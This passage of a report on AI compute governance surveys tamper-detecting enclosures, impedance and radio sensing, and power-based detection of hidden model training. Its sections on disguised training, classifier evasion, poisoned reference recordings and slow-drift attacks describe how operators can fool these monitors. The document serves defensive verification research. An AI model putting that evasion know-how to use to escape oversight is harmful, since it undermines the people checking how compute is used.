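where *L* is its inductance and *C* its capacitance. A capacitor of 100 nanofarads with an inductance of 0.5 nanohenries resonates near 22.5 megahertz. At that frequency the effects of *L* and *C* cancel, only a small resistance is left, and the impedance profile dips. Suppose somebody replaces the capacitor with a cheaper one that has the same capacitance but an inductance of 0.6 nanohenries. The dip moves to about 20.5 megahertz, although the label on the part may be the same. If somebody removes the capacitor altogether, the dip becomes shallower or disappears.

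An added chip also causes a detectable electrical change, because it normally draws its power from the PDN. Its pins, package and circuits have their own capacitance, inductance and resistance, which affect the PDN even when the chip is inactive.

### Why small impedances are hard to measure

The usual instrument is a vector network analyser. It sends a sine wave down a cable, measures the wave that comes back, and repeats this at each frequency. The ratio of the returning wave to the outgoing one is the reflection coefficient,

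Γ = (*Z* − *Z*<sub>0</sub>)/(*Z* + *Z*<sub>0</sub>)

where *Z*<sub>0</sub> is the impedance of the cable, usually 50 ohms. If *Z* is also 50 ohms, nothing comes back and Γ is 0. A perfect short circuit gives −1.

A PDN is designed to be close to a short circuit because a low impedance keeps the supply voltage steady. If an alteration raises its impedance at some frequency by 10%, from 0.050 to 0.055 ohms, Γ moves from −0.9980 to −0.9978, a change of only 0.0002. The same 10% increase in a 50-ohm component would move Γ by about 0.048, roughly 240 times as much.

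A second connection makes the measurement easier. The analyser sends the wave past the PDN towards another port, and the PDN's low impedance diverts nearly all of it to ground. In the example, the fraction of the wave that reaches the second port is about 0.0020 before the alteration and 0.0022 afterwards. The difference is still 0.0002, but it is now 1/10 of the measured signal instead of 1/5000.

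Measurements of AI chips would need to be much more precise. As a rough illustration, a chip might draw 1,000 amperes and tolerate a 50-millivolt dip when that current switches on. Its PDN impedance would have to be at most 0.05 milliohms, a thousandth of the value in the example. A 10% change in that impedance would move Γ by 0.0000002.

### PDNPulse and ordinary circuit boards

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, used the two-port method to search for malicious changes on a range of circuit boards. They touched probes, which cost about $20 each, to several points on an unpowered board. They then measured the impedance at each point and the transfer impedance between each pair of points, at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz. Transfer impedance relates the current entering at one point to the voltage it causes at the other. Five points give 15 profiles, one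 for each point and one for each pair.

The team compared boards by calculating the Fréchet distance between their profiles. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither can turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Because it depends on the shape of the whole curve, an attacker can't defeat it by restoring the impedance at a few frequencies. The team set the alarm threshold above the distances it measured between genuine boards.

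The boards included two models built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture.

| Board | Genuine | Altered | Alteration | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microcontroller board | 4 | The same 4 | Added microcontroller or 1-ohm resistor | None |
| Arduino Due | 5 | 5 | Three small malicious circuits | None |
| PYNQ-Z1 (FPGA) | 3 | 2 | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | None |
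| PYNQ-Z2 (FPGA) | 3 | 2 | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | False alarms and misses |
| MSI H310M desktop motherboard | 4 | 3 | A different model of one transistor | None |
| Intel I350-T4 network card | 3 | 3 | Counterfeit card | None |
| Arduino Uno | 13 | 26 | Copies from two other vendors | None |

The motherboard result is the most encouraging for larger equipment. The board has hundreds of components and more than 30 supply voltages, yet the measurements picked out one small transistor. To confirm the cause, the team swapped the transistors between four boards, and the profiles followed the transistors. Ordinary repair work had little effect. Removing the main chips from the PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldering them back on moved the profiles by 2.7 to 11.4 units, against a threshold of 100.

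The samples are too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. The largest group had 13 genuine Arduino Uno boards, and although none of them caused a false alarm, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

Differences between production batches can cause errors, as the PYNQ-Z2 boards show. Two of the three genuine boards had main chips made in week 33 of 2020, while the third had a chip from week 21. Genuine boards from different weeks differed more from each other than one of them did from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold could separate genuine boards from altered ones. One vendor's Arduino copies also came from two batches that looked identical but had different profiles.

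Zhu and colleagues address this by collecting reference boards from every batch and assigning each new board to the group it most resembles. With three measuring points and four reference boards per group, this method sorted the Arduino Uno boards without error. But the verifier has to know about every legitimate batch, including those in which the manufacturer changed a supplier without announcing it.

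#### Where an attacker could hide

Accuracy depends on the number and position of the measuring points. On the Arduino Due, it ranged from 62% to 91% with a single point, while every combination of four points gave 100%.

An attacker might also place an implant right next to the capacitors that steady the power supply, whose low impedance masks the implant's small contribution. In a simulation with six capacitors, single-point measurements were hardly better than guessing unless the probe was at the implant's location. Transfer impedance worked better if the implant lay between the two probes, but accuracy fell to 59% when the probes were at opposite ends of the network. Doubling the number of capacitors made every measurement worse. Zhu and colleagues accept that high-performance boards are harder to check because their PDNs need very low impedance. AI accelerator boards are an extreme example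 of such boards.

Other attacks avoid the PDN. An implant could carry its own battery or draw power from a data line, though *PDNPulse* describes both as difficult to hide from other inspections. The paper also excludes attackers who undo their changes before the measurement. An owner who knows the inspection date could remove an implant the day before, so the wall has to be monitored between inspections.

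### Telling a worn chip from a new one

Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik tried to detect when a chip had been replaced with another of the same model, such as a used chip sold as new. They measured reflections from the supply lines of 12 microcontrollers from one STMicroelectronics family and 10 from another, at 5,000 frequencies from 1 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. They used the average as a reference and allowed three standard deviations on either side for manufacturing variation.

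The researchers compared readings with the power on and off to find the part of the profile that depends on the chip rather than the board. The largest differences were between about 50 and 130 megahertz. They then aged one chip from each family by running encryption software on it for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of the normal 3.3. Readings from both aged chips fell outside the band in the expected range of frequencies. A third chip, which they had damaged with 6 volts, differed over a wider range, mostly at lower frequencies.

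That makes three correct detections out of three, but Safa and colleagues do not report how often a new, genuine chip would fall outside the band at one of the 5,000 frequencies. The verifier must also stop the chip's clock, because activity changes the impedance, and even loading different firmware can change it. An AI chip would therefore have to pause in a known state for every check.

The result also complicates governance because legitimate use ages a chip too. An accelerator that has run at full power for two years may no longer match the profile it had when new, and the verifier would have to distinguish this wear from a replacement.

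### Sensors on the chip itself

Measurement probes are inconvenient in a sealed enclosure because their cables need an opening in the wall, and an owner who controls the other end of the cables could feed in false signals. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2022) avoided external instruments by programming a network analyser into the FPGAs on a family of development boards. The paper reported that the analyser could detect changes as slight as polishing the chip package or holding an electromagnetic probe close to it, both of which are preparations for reading secrets from a chip.

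*ChipletQuake* extends the idea to a package that holds several chiplets, small chips that work together as one. Its hardware, the AMD VU37P, resembles an AI accelerator more closely than the other boards do. It is a high-end FPGA with three programmable chiplets and high-bandwidth memory. One chiplet, the verifier, checks its neighbours through the PDN they share.

The verifier chiplet contains 32 monitoring blocks. Each has a circuit that draws pulses of current at a chosen frequency, which makes the shared supply voltage fluctuate. The size of the fluctuation depends on the impedance of the whole package. Each block also has a sensor that measures how far a signal travels along a chain of logic gates in a fixed time. When the voltage drops, the gates slow down and the signal travels a shorter distance. By sweeping many frequencies, the verifier builds a profile of its surroundings without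 any data connection to the other chiplets.

Monfared and colleagues imitated physical tampering by reconfiguring the FPGA. To represent a change to the interposer, they compared a design that used 129 of the interposer's connections with one that used 133. They also rearranged a circuit on the chiplet farthest from the verifier without changing its function, and added a hidden circuit to an encryption unit to leak the key through its power consumption. A statistical test distinguished the altered design from the original in each case. When they measured the unaltered encryption unit twice, the test found no significant difference.

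These experiments show high sensitivity, but on only one device, so they do not account for the variation between units that caused errors in *PDNPulse*. They also do not give a detection rate. Rearranging an FPGA's circuits differs from soldering a wire to an interposer or replacing a chiplet. The statistical test shows only that two sets of readings differ, and with 500 or 1,000 readings per set, a small temperature change might be enough to produce a difference. A GPU's circuits are fixed at manufacture, so Nvidia or another maker would have to design the sensors into the chip.

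*ChipletQuake* includes a defence against an owner who records good readings and replays them later. For each check, the verifier picks a random combination of current sources, sensors and frequencies, and compares the response with a reference for that combination. This helps only if the owner can't predict the response. The power delivery network (PDN) responds almost linearly to small signals, so an owner who could measure each source and sensor separately might be able to calculate the responses to other combinations.

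### Which part changed?

*There's Waldo* (2025) tries to locate the altered component from the impedance profile, so that inspectors know what to check. The study reproduced various kinds of tampering on circuit boards and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise them. The classifier was right 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then used a technique called SHAP to calculate how much each frequency had contributed to each decision, which can help an inspector work out where to look. If the decision was based on frequencies around 20 megahertz, for example, the ceramic capacitors are a better place to look than the chip. However, the approach depends on examples of known tampering, and an attacker may invent an alteration that is not among them.

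### Anti-tamper radio

Radio waves in a metal case bounce off the walls and everything inside, and a receiver picks up the sum of the reflections. Moving a cable or inserting a probe changes that sum. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues tested whether detecting such changes could protect a whole server without a mesh around it.

They placed two antennas in the case and measured the strength of the signal between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz, which took a quarter of a second. If the strength at one frequency is *a* now and was *b* in the reference measurement, the difference score at that frequency is

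*d* = (*a* − *b*)²/(*a*² + *b*²)

The score is 0 if nothing has changed. A 10% drop in signal strength gives about 0.006, and a 50% drop gives 0.2. The monitor averages the scores over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Dividing by *a*² + *b*² makes frequencies with weak signals count as much as those with strong ones.

A robot imitated attacks by lowering needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Needles had little effect in the first 10 millimetres because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall. A circuit board or radio-absorbing material in the box made detection harder by weakening the reflections.

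#### Ten days in a running server

The team then used a working Dell PowerEdge 2850, an air-cooled server with two processors. Starting the fans shifted the radio response abruptly. The response also varied with the computing load, which changed the processors' temperature by more than 20 °C.

To deal with this, the monitor first took 300 readings while the load varied at random and nobody tampered with the server. It discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This calibration needs no examples of attacks, so a manufacturer could repeat it on every unit without drilling holes.

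For ten days, the load alternated between idle and full while the robot inserted a 1-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres. With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions. The researchers chose both thresholds after seeing the results, so thresholds fixed in advance might do worse.

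The 117 positions also leave out about 50 that the robot could reach but the two antennas covered poorly. More antennas might help, but the underside of the main board would probably remain exposed because it lies close to the metal floor of the case. Attackers might also replace the steel needle with a very thin wire on a plastic support, which would leave less metal for the radio waves to hit. Staat and colleagues did not test this.

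#### A case that can change its reflections

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel of small, electronically switched reflectors. The monitor switches them to change the paths of the radio waves, and could search for a setting that makes its measurements less sensitive to a fan and more sensitive to an intruding object.

Such a setting would have to allow almost no false alarms. If each reading had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a monitor that took one reading a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day, which is far too many for an enclosure that erases its keys in response.

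Anti-tamper radio is attractive for large enclosures because it needs only a few antennas, and an engineer can open the case, repair the server and take a new reference measurement. But an AI server is harder to monitor than the Dell machine because its fans or coolant remove far more heat and its load can change abruptly across many chips at once. The monitor also needs constant power, as a battery-backed mesh does.

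### Would encryption solve the problem more cheaply?

*SoK*, a 2025 survey by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, argues that much of this research targets attacks that ordinary security design can already stop. Papers on new sensors often cite "The Big Hack", a Bloomberg story about spy chips allegedly planted on server motherboards. Others cite the modchips that let people run pirated games on consoles, or reports that US intelligence intercepted equipment in transit and altered it. According to the survey, most of these attacks succeeded, or could have succeeded, because designers left out basic protections or implemented them badly.

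Those protections work between any two chips that can perform cryptography. The chips prove their identities to each other with secret keys and then encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. An implant on the wire between them can read only encrypted data, and the receiving chip detects any change. A processor also uses secure boot and encrypts the data it stores in external memory.

This defence works equally well against implants of any size, whereas a PDN sensor may miss a small enough one. Attackers can then tamper only inside the chip, where the features they need to manipulate are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on a board.

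Microsoft's consoles illustrate the argument, because none of the fixes described here required a sensor for altered hardware. The original Xbox sent a decryption key across its board unprotected, and hackers read it. On the Xbox 360, they got past a signature check with a brief, precisely timed reset pulse. Microsoft stopped this attack in the last version of the board by adding random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset signal. According to the survey, there is no known successful modchip for the Xbox One, whose main chip is designed to treat everything else on the board as untrusted.

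The same reasoning applies to flexHEG, where an owner might try to rewire a board so that data bypasses the guarantee processor. If the accelerator accepted work only over an authenticated, encrypted link with that processor, the rewiring would achieve nothing, and nobody would need to detect it electrically. It makes sense to build this protection first, since it has to be designed into the chips anyway.

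#### What encryption leaves open

Harrison and colleagues still recommend sensors for the gaps that cryptography leaves, several of which matter for AI governance.

Voltage regulators, reset lines and simple analogue sensors can't perform cryptography. If the guarantee processor reads the accelerator's power consumption from a sensor on the board, an owner could solder a bypass around that sensor. Part of the current would then go unmeasured, and the guarantee processor would sign a reading that is too low. Electrical sensing of the board might reveal the bypass, and an intact enclosure would prevent it.

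Attacks on the chip itself are the most serious gap. The survey treats the chip as a safe boundary because opening one usually costs more than the secret is worth. It makes an exception for highly critical systems with state adversaries, which need defences within the chip as well. An owner who wants a signing key could move the chip to a board built for eavesdropping, open its package or polish its silicon. All of these change the chip's electrical surroundings, so a sensor running at the time could erase the key. This is the strongest case for the on-chip measurements in *ImpedanceVerif*.

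Encryption also can't stop someone from physically destroying the equipment, for example by adding a circuit that disables a fan. An owner has little reason to destroy its own chips, so the danger comes mainly from outside saboteurs.

The survey's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. Most research teams test their sensors on alterations they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. Few have measured how well a skilled attacker could hide an implant. Harrison and colleagues know of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing and the environment affect the readings.

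### Reference measurements for thousands of servers

One way to obtain a reference is to measure a few trusted boards and apply the result to every unit of the same design. This can expose alterations made before the enclosure is sealed, but the threshold has to allow for differences between batches. Measuring each server when it is sealed removes those differences and permits a tighter threshold, but the reference will then include any alterations already made.

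*Parasitic Circus*, by Safa, Schaumont and Tajik, explores predicting the profile from the board's design, which would remove the need for a trusted sample. The prediction is accurate only if the simulation includes each component's small, unintended resistance and inductance. Manufacturers' tolerances for these values vary, so an attacker may be able to keep changes within them.

Even a good method produces many false alarms when it checks many servers. If the 3.3% error rate of the classifier in *There's Waldo* also applied to unaltered hardware, a check of 100,000 unaltered servers would wrongly flag 3,300. A method that was wrong only once in a thousand checks would still flag 100. If another ten servers had been altered and this method caught them all, inspectors would have to examine about 110 machines to find the ten. That may be acceptable for an annual check followed by an inspection,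 but not for a continuous check that disables the hardware.

Ageing makes the problem worse. Staat and colleagues suggest renewing the reference gradually, so that slow, harmless changes don't accumulate. An attacker could exploit this by working slowly. If the monitor allows changes of up to 5 units and replaces its reference with each new reading, an attacker could shift the reading by 80 units in twenty steps of 4 without triggering an alarm.

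The monitor could prevent this by also keeping the original reference and limiting the total drift it accepts. Setting that limit requires data on how far unaltered servers drift over their working lives. The longest test of a complete machine described here lasted ten days, while an AI server may run for years.

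## Can electrical measurements reveal unauthorised use?

A company can use an AI chip in a forbidden way without unsealing or altering it. For example, an agreement might let the company run an existing model for its customers (inference) but forbid it to train a new one. To detect such training, a verifier has to measure what the chips are doing.

Power readings can help reveal unauthorised use. They put an upper bound on how much computation a chip could have done, and experiments in 2026 used them to tell training from other work about 97% of the time. However, those experiments covered only single GPUs and small servers, and some attempts to disguise the workload succeeded.

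### What different sampling rates show

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current. The supply keeps its voltage nearly constant, so most of the information about a chip's activity is in the current. How much of that information a sensor captures depends largely on how often it takes a reading.

| Readings | What they can show |
|---|---|
| One total per day | Whether the chip was on, and how much energy it used |
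| One per second | How hard the chip is working, and when its load changes |
| 2 to 20 per second | The rhythm of computation and communication in a large training run |
| Tens of thousands per second | The stages of a single training step, and so perhaps the type of workload |

When many chips train a model together, their power draw is high while they calculate and lower while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. More frequent readings can show the stages within a cycle. During training, each chip runs examples through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then updates the weights, whereas inference involves only the forward pass.

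The sensor also has to cover every path by which current reaches the chip. A GPU on a plug-in card draws power through both its slot and separate cables. The Accelerated Computing research group had to modify the slot adapters in its computing cluster to measure both with PowerSensor3, an open-source sensor.

### How much computation the energy allows

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to *EnergAIzer* (2026), and peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Training runs keep chips well below their peak, so assume 40% utilisation, or 396 trillion operations a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, then needs

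10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

and, at 0.7 kilowatts per chip,

70 million hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 49 million kWh = 49 GWh

This is equivalent to running 16,000 chips for six months at about 11 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment.

A verifier can also do the calculation in reverse. If the chips at a site used only 5 GWh, they could have done about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations even at peak speed, so the site did not reach the threshold. If they used 49 GWh, the verifier learns much less, because the same energy could have gone into one run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred permitted runs of 10<sup>24</sup>, or months of answering customers' questions.

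#### How much an operator could hide

The operator can also change how much energy each operation takes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation and *P*<sub>0</sub> the power that the equipment draws for everything else. They measured *r* on Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator. Changing the number format altered it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data by a factor of nearly 2, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The extremes were 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit calculations on zeros and 19.5 for 32-bit calculations on the most demanding data.

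This gives a cheating operator room to hide work. Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work at 42% of the A100's peak, or 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, but the operator chooses data that needs only the lower one, which frees 143 watts. Uncertainty about *P*<sub>0</sub> adds another 41 watts. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the team's measurements took 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts can power about 360 trillion of them a second. That is 116% of the chip's 16-bit peak, but it fits into the chip's spare time because these are 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast.

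This is a worst case, and an operator may not be able to achieve all of these savings at once. The team therefore also ran honest and cheating programs that used equal amounts of energy. The cheating programs hid work worth up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

More information reduces the worst case considerably. Each row of the table adds to what the verifier knows in the row above.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
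|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again on trusted hardware | 34% |
| That any hidden work resembles the AI calculations the team measured | 7.1% |
| That the chip was never cold and unused during the period | 5.9% |

The drop to 34% depends on the verifier knowing the chip's clock speed and voltage, which both affect the energy per operation. Without them the figure stays near 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to get them. A guarantee processor inside an enclosure might supply both, which would make the power meter far more useful.

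The remaining uncertainty matters for a large cluster. About 32,000 H100s running at peak speed could do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. If the A100 percentages applied to such a cluster, which nobody has tested, 5.9% of those operations would be below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, but 34% would be more than three times the threshold.

### Recognising training

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report, that even fine-grained power data could not reliably identify workloads, whether or not the operator tried to hide them. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power alone could not separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no study had published false-positive rates for detecting training from power.

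Two experiments later in 2026 produced better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a GPU was training a model. On types of GPU missing from its training data, it was at least 99.4% accurate for undisguised workloads.

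In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp measured only current. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 made little difference.

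These results overturn the Oxford judgement for broad types of work on a single GPU in a laboratory. They do not show that a verifier could identify a particular model, and there could still be too many false flags for inspectors to handle. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the half-minute windows in which the GPU was not training a model. If a verifier checked every half-minute separately, it would get about 88 false flags a day from a GPU that never did any training.

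#### Disguised training

Both teams then tried to disguise training as other work. The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The updates are brief, and the operator can scatter them among long stretches of real inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 models, training the classifier on three disguises at a time and testing it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under diluted LoRA, depending on the model. They then added a rule that detects the short dip in power when the chip updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. However, every training recording contained at least one complete update, and a verifier's random five-second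 sample might not.

Rahman and Tajdari went further by giving the attacker the classifier. In one attack, the operator ran a copy and trained only while its estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such attacks evaded an earlier version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on some of them, it detected 43% to 87% of attacks of kinds it had not been trained on.

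The researchers treat a stolen classifier as a disaster scenario. In flexHEG, operators could normally have access to the classifier, because the guarantee processor's design and checking rules would be open source. The verifier would then have to assume that every operator can practise evading the detector.

However, the four disguise methods on the H200 slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model. An operator who uses them needs more chips or more time, and either makes the project harder to hide.

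#### Comparing the readings with a declaration

A verifier can check whether the chip is doing its declared work, rather than try to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 while it was idle and while it ran inference on a small language model, and used these recordings as the reference. An isolation forest algorithm then scored how unusual each new five-second window was. It used no recordings of the chip training a model.

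The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When run continuously, it also detected all 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training, typically within three seconds.

The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the GPU was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Inference caused no false alarms, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the results are compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour during inference.

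An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, so an undeclared physics simulation would look as suspicious as undeclared model training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When the researcher left idle periods out of them entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which any verifier would notice. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The alarm threshold came from 340 windows of declared work, and adding 18 windows of training raised it enough to hide one training run completely, without causing any alarms during declared work. The monitor still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested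 that it was working. A verifier therefore has to prevent the operator from training during the reference recordings, and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

A real operator would have far more to declare than one model of 168 million parameters. The experiment also left out diluted LoRA and disguises adapted to the detector.

#### From one chip to a data centre

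A meter on a data centre's main supply is easier to install than a sensor on every chip, but the signals of many jobs overlap there. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and looked for the one-second rhythm of a large training run. They used a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a changing frequency, because the rhythm changes speed as chips overheat or network links become congested.

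With at least two readings a second, the tracker detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs in five minutes and raised false alarms in 1% of the periods without a main training run. Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle defeated it over short periods. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the tracker still caught at least 87% of these runs over a whole day.

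In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If the increase were similar at a larger scale, the 49 GWh run would need about 95 to 180 GWh, which a simple energy meter would record.

These results come from simulated power data in which one job dominated the site. Other programs with a regular cycle can also trigger the tracker, and it would miss a training method without a shared rhythm.

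### Why the sensor and its key belong inside the enclosure

All these methods need genuine readings. Nvidia's built-in telemetry passes through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent values or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a tamper-resistant path from the sensor to the monitor, a signing key held in hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring software. To prevent replay, the verifier can send a fresh random number that the monitor must sign together with the reading.

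The random number shows that the signature is new, but not that the reading matches the current the chip is drawing. An operator could bypass a sensor outside the enclosure or copy a key stored there, so the sensor, the key and the wiring between them all have to be inside. The sensor should also be close to the chip, because a battery or a bank of capacitors between the two could smooth out the regular changes in current that training causes.

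The flexHEG prototype is a step towards such a sensor. According to Petrie and Aarne, it is an additional component that measures the accelerator's power at high resolution from outside the chip. This makes it suitable for retrofitting, because the chip does not have to change. In a finished flexHEG device, the component would be inside the secure enclosure.

A verifier could also install its own external meter, as in the H200 experiments. The operator could not falsify that meter's readings through software, but the meter and its connection to the supply would need their own protection against tampering.

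### Checking power against other measurements

Power readings are more useful when combined with other data from inside the enclosure. Suppose an A100's performance counters show 50 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Based on the highest values that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured, those operations would need at most 110 watts, and everything else at most another 101 watts. If the power sensor reads 350 watts, 139 watts are unexplained, so either the counters are wrong or the chip is doing something else. The unexplained power is enough for about 55 trillion hidden operations a second of the kind found in a real language model.

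Other measurements can narrow down the possible explanations. A snapshot of the accelerator's memory could show whether the weights are changing. Network traffic shows which chips are working together. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, training across several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the multi-GPU training.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor could collect this data from a spare expansion slot, where it could read the accelerator's memory, or from inside the network card, which already handles traffic to the rest of the cluster. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify memory readings on their way to an expansion slot.

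Combining the counters with power measurements helps only if the two are independent. An operator who controls the firmware might falsify both. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest giving each kind of sensor its own key, so that an attacker would have to defeat several devices and keep their false readings consistent.

Existing privacy features interfere with these checks. When an H100 runs in confidential-computing mode, it disables its performance counters and blocks direct access to its memory, according to the security company Edgeless Systems. Nvidia would have to give the guarantee processor a protected exception to these restrictions, or the verifier would have to rely on measurements of power and network traffic.

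### What the readings give away

The details in electrical measurements that help a verifier recognise training can also expose the owner's secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a GPU running an AI model, even under confidential computing. Encryption does not prevent this, because the chip has to work on unencrypted data, and that data affects how much power the chip draws. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes some supercomputers that already measure the power of entire server boards at this rate. Other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

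Aggregating the readings removes most of this detail. An hourly total replaces 3.6 million readings with one, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to extract data from aggregated readings in the same way. The total still reveals roughly how much computation the owner did, which may be commercially or militarily sensitive. Aggregation also removes the rhythm that identifies training.

Intermediate rates offer a compromise. The simulated data-centre meter needed only two readings a second, one five-hundredth of the rate in the Oxford warning. The telemetry in the nine-GPU study was slower still, and it did not include weights, training data or code. But even slow readings can show when a company is training, and the amount of memory in use can suggest the size of its model. The method that compares current with a declaration, by contrast, takes about 200,000 readings a second.

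A guarantee processor could analyse the readings inside the enclosure, delete them, and send the verifier only a short signed result, such as "no undeclared work in the past hour". If the owner trusts the processor, this would allow high sampling rates without sending the detailed trace to anyone. However, after an alarm, inspectors would have no recording to help them work out what had happened. Keeping an encrypted copy that opens only with the consent of both sides would solve that problem, but a spy could try to steal it.

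Precise timestamps need similar care because someone can estimate where the sensors are by comparing when several of them recorded the same sharp sound or electromagnetic pulse. Harack and colleagues point out this danger for military hardware, whose owner may be willing to prove what a chip is doing but not to reveal where it is.

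## What should happen when tampering is detected?

When a sensor detects a breach, the enclosure's response can range from logging the event to destroying the chip. A mild response is enough if the verifier only needs to know which chips' records it can still trust. If a rule has to bind an owner who has openly stopped cooperating, the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can prevent it, which means a false alarm would destroy working hardware.

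### From a log entry to a dead chip

| Response | What it protects | How fast it must act | Power it needs | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record the event** | The verifier's knowledge that a breach happened | Before the attacker can reach the log | A little, even while the server is off | Yes, after an inspection |
| **Stop sending "all OK"** | The same knowledge, with early warning | Before the attacker can copy the key that signs the messages | None, because silence is the alarm | Yes, after an inspection |
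| **Refuse to sign attestations** | The verifier, from false statements | Before the attacker controls the signing circuit | A little, to remember the alarm | Yes, after an inspection |
| **Erase keys** | The keys and everything encrypted with them | Within about a millisecond | A small reserve inside the enclosure | Only with a backup or new keys |
| **Disable the chip permanently** | Rules on future use | Before the attacker can disconnect the mechanism | Usually a stored burst of energy | No |

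Some commercial equipment already responds more strongly to more serious signs of tampering. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a guide to the company's Luna key-storage modules, a slightly abnormal temperature or voltage only causes a warning, which clears when the reading recovers. A larger deviation or an opened case halts the module, and by default it stays halted until a security officer clears the alarm. Customers can also set the module to delete its users' accounts and storage areas, and can later restore the contents from a backup.

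A log is the weakest response because an attacker who gets inside may be able to delete the entry. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any accelerator that misses one. If the signals are hourly, the verifier learns of a breach within about an hour, even if the attacker cut the network cable first. Like the power readings, each signal must be signed and include a fresh number from the verifier. A failed power supply also stops the signals, so somebody has to inspect the accelerator in person to tell a fault from an attack.

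Refusing to sign gives the verifier similar protection and leaves the chip usable. But the signing key is still inside, and an attacker who has opened the enclosure may be able to extract it and sign whatever they like. Erasing the key prevents this. It also protects a model's weights if the chip stores them only in encrypted form.

Whether an erased key can safely be restored depends on what it is used for. A company can keep a backup of the key to its own data, but a backup of an attestation key would let its holder impersonate the chip. If an attestation key is erased, a trusted party should instead inspect the hardware and issue a new key.

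### When a broken seal is enough

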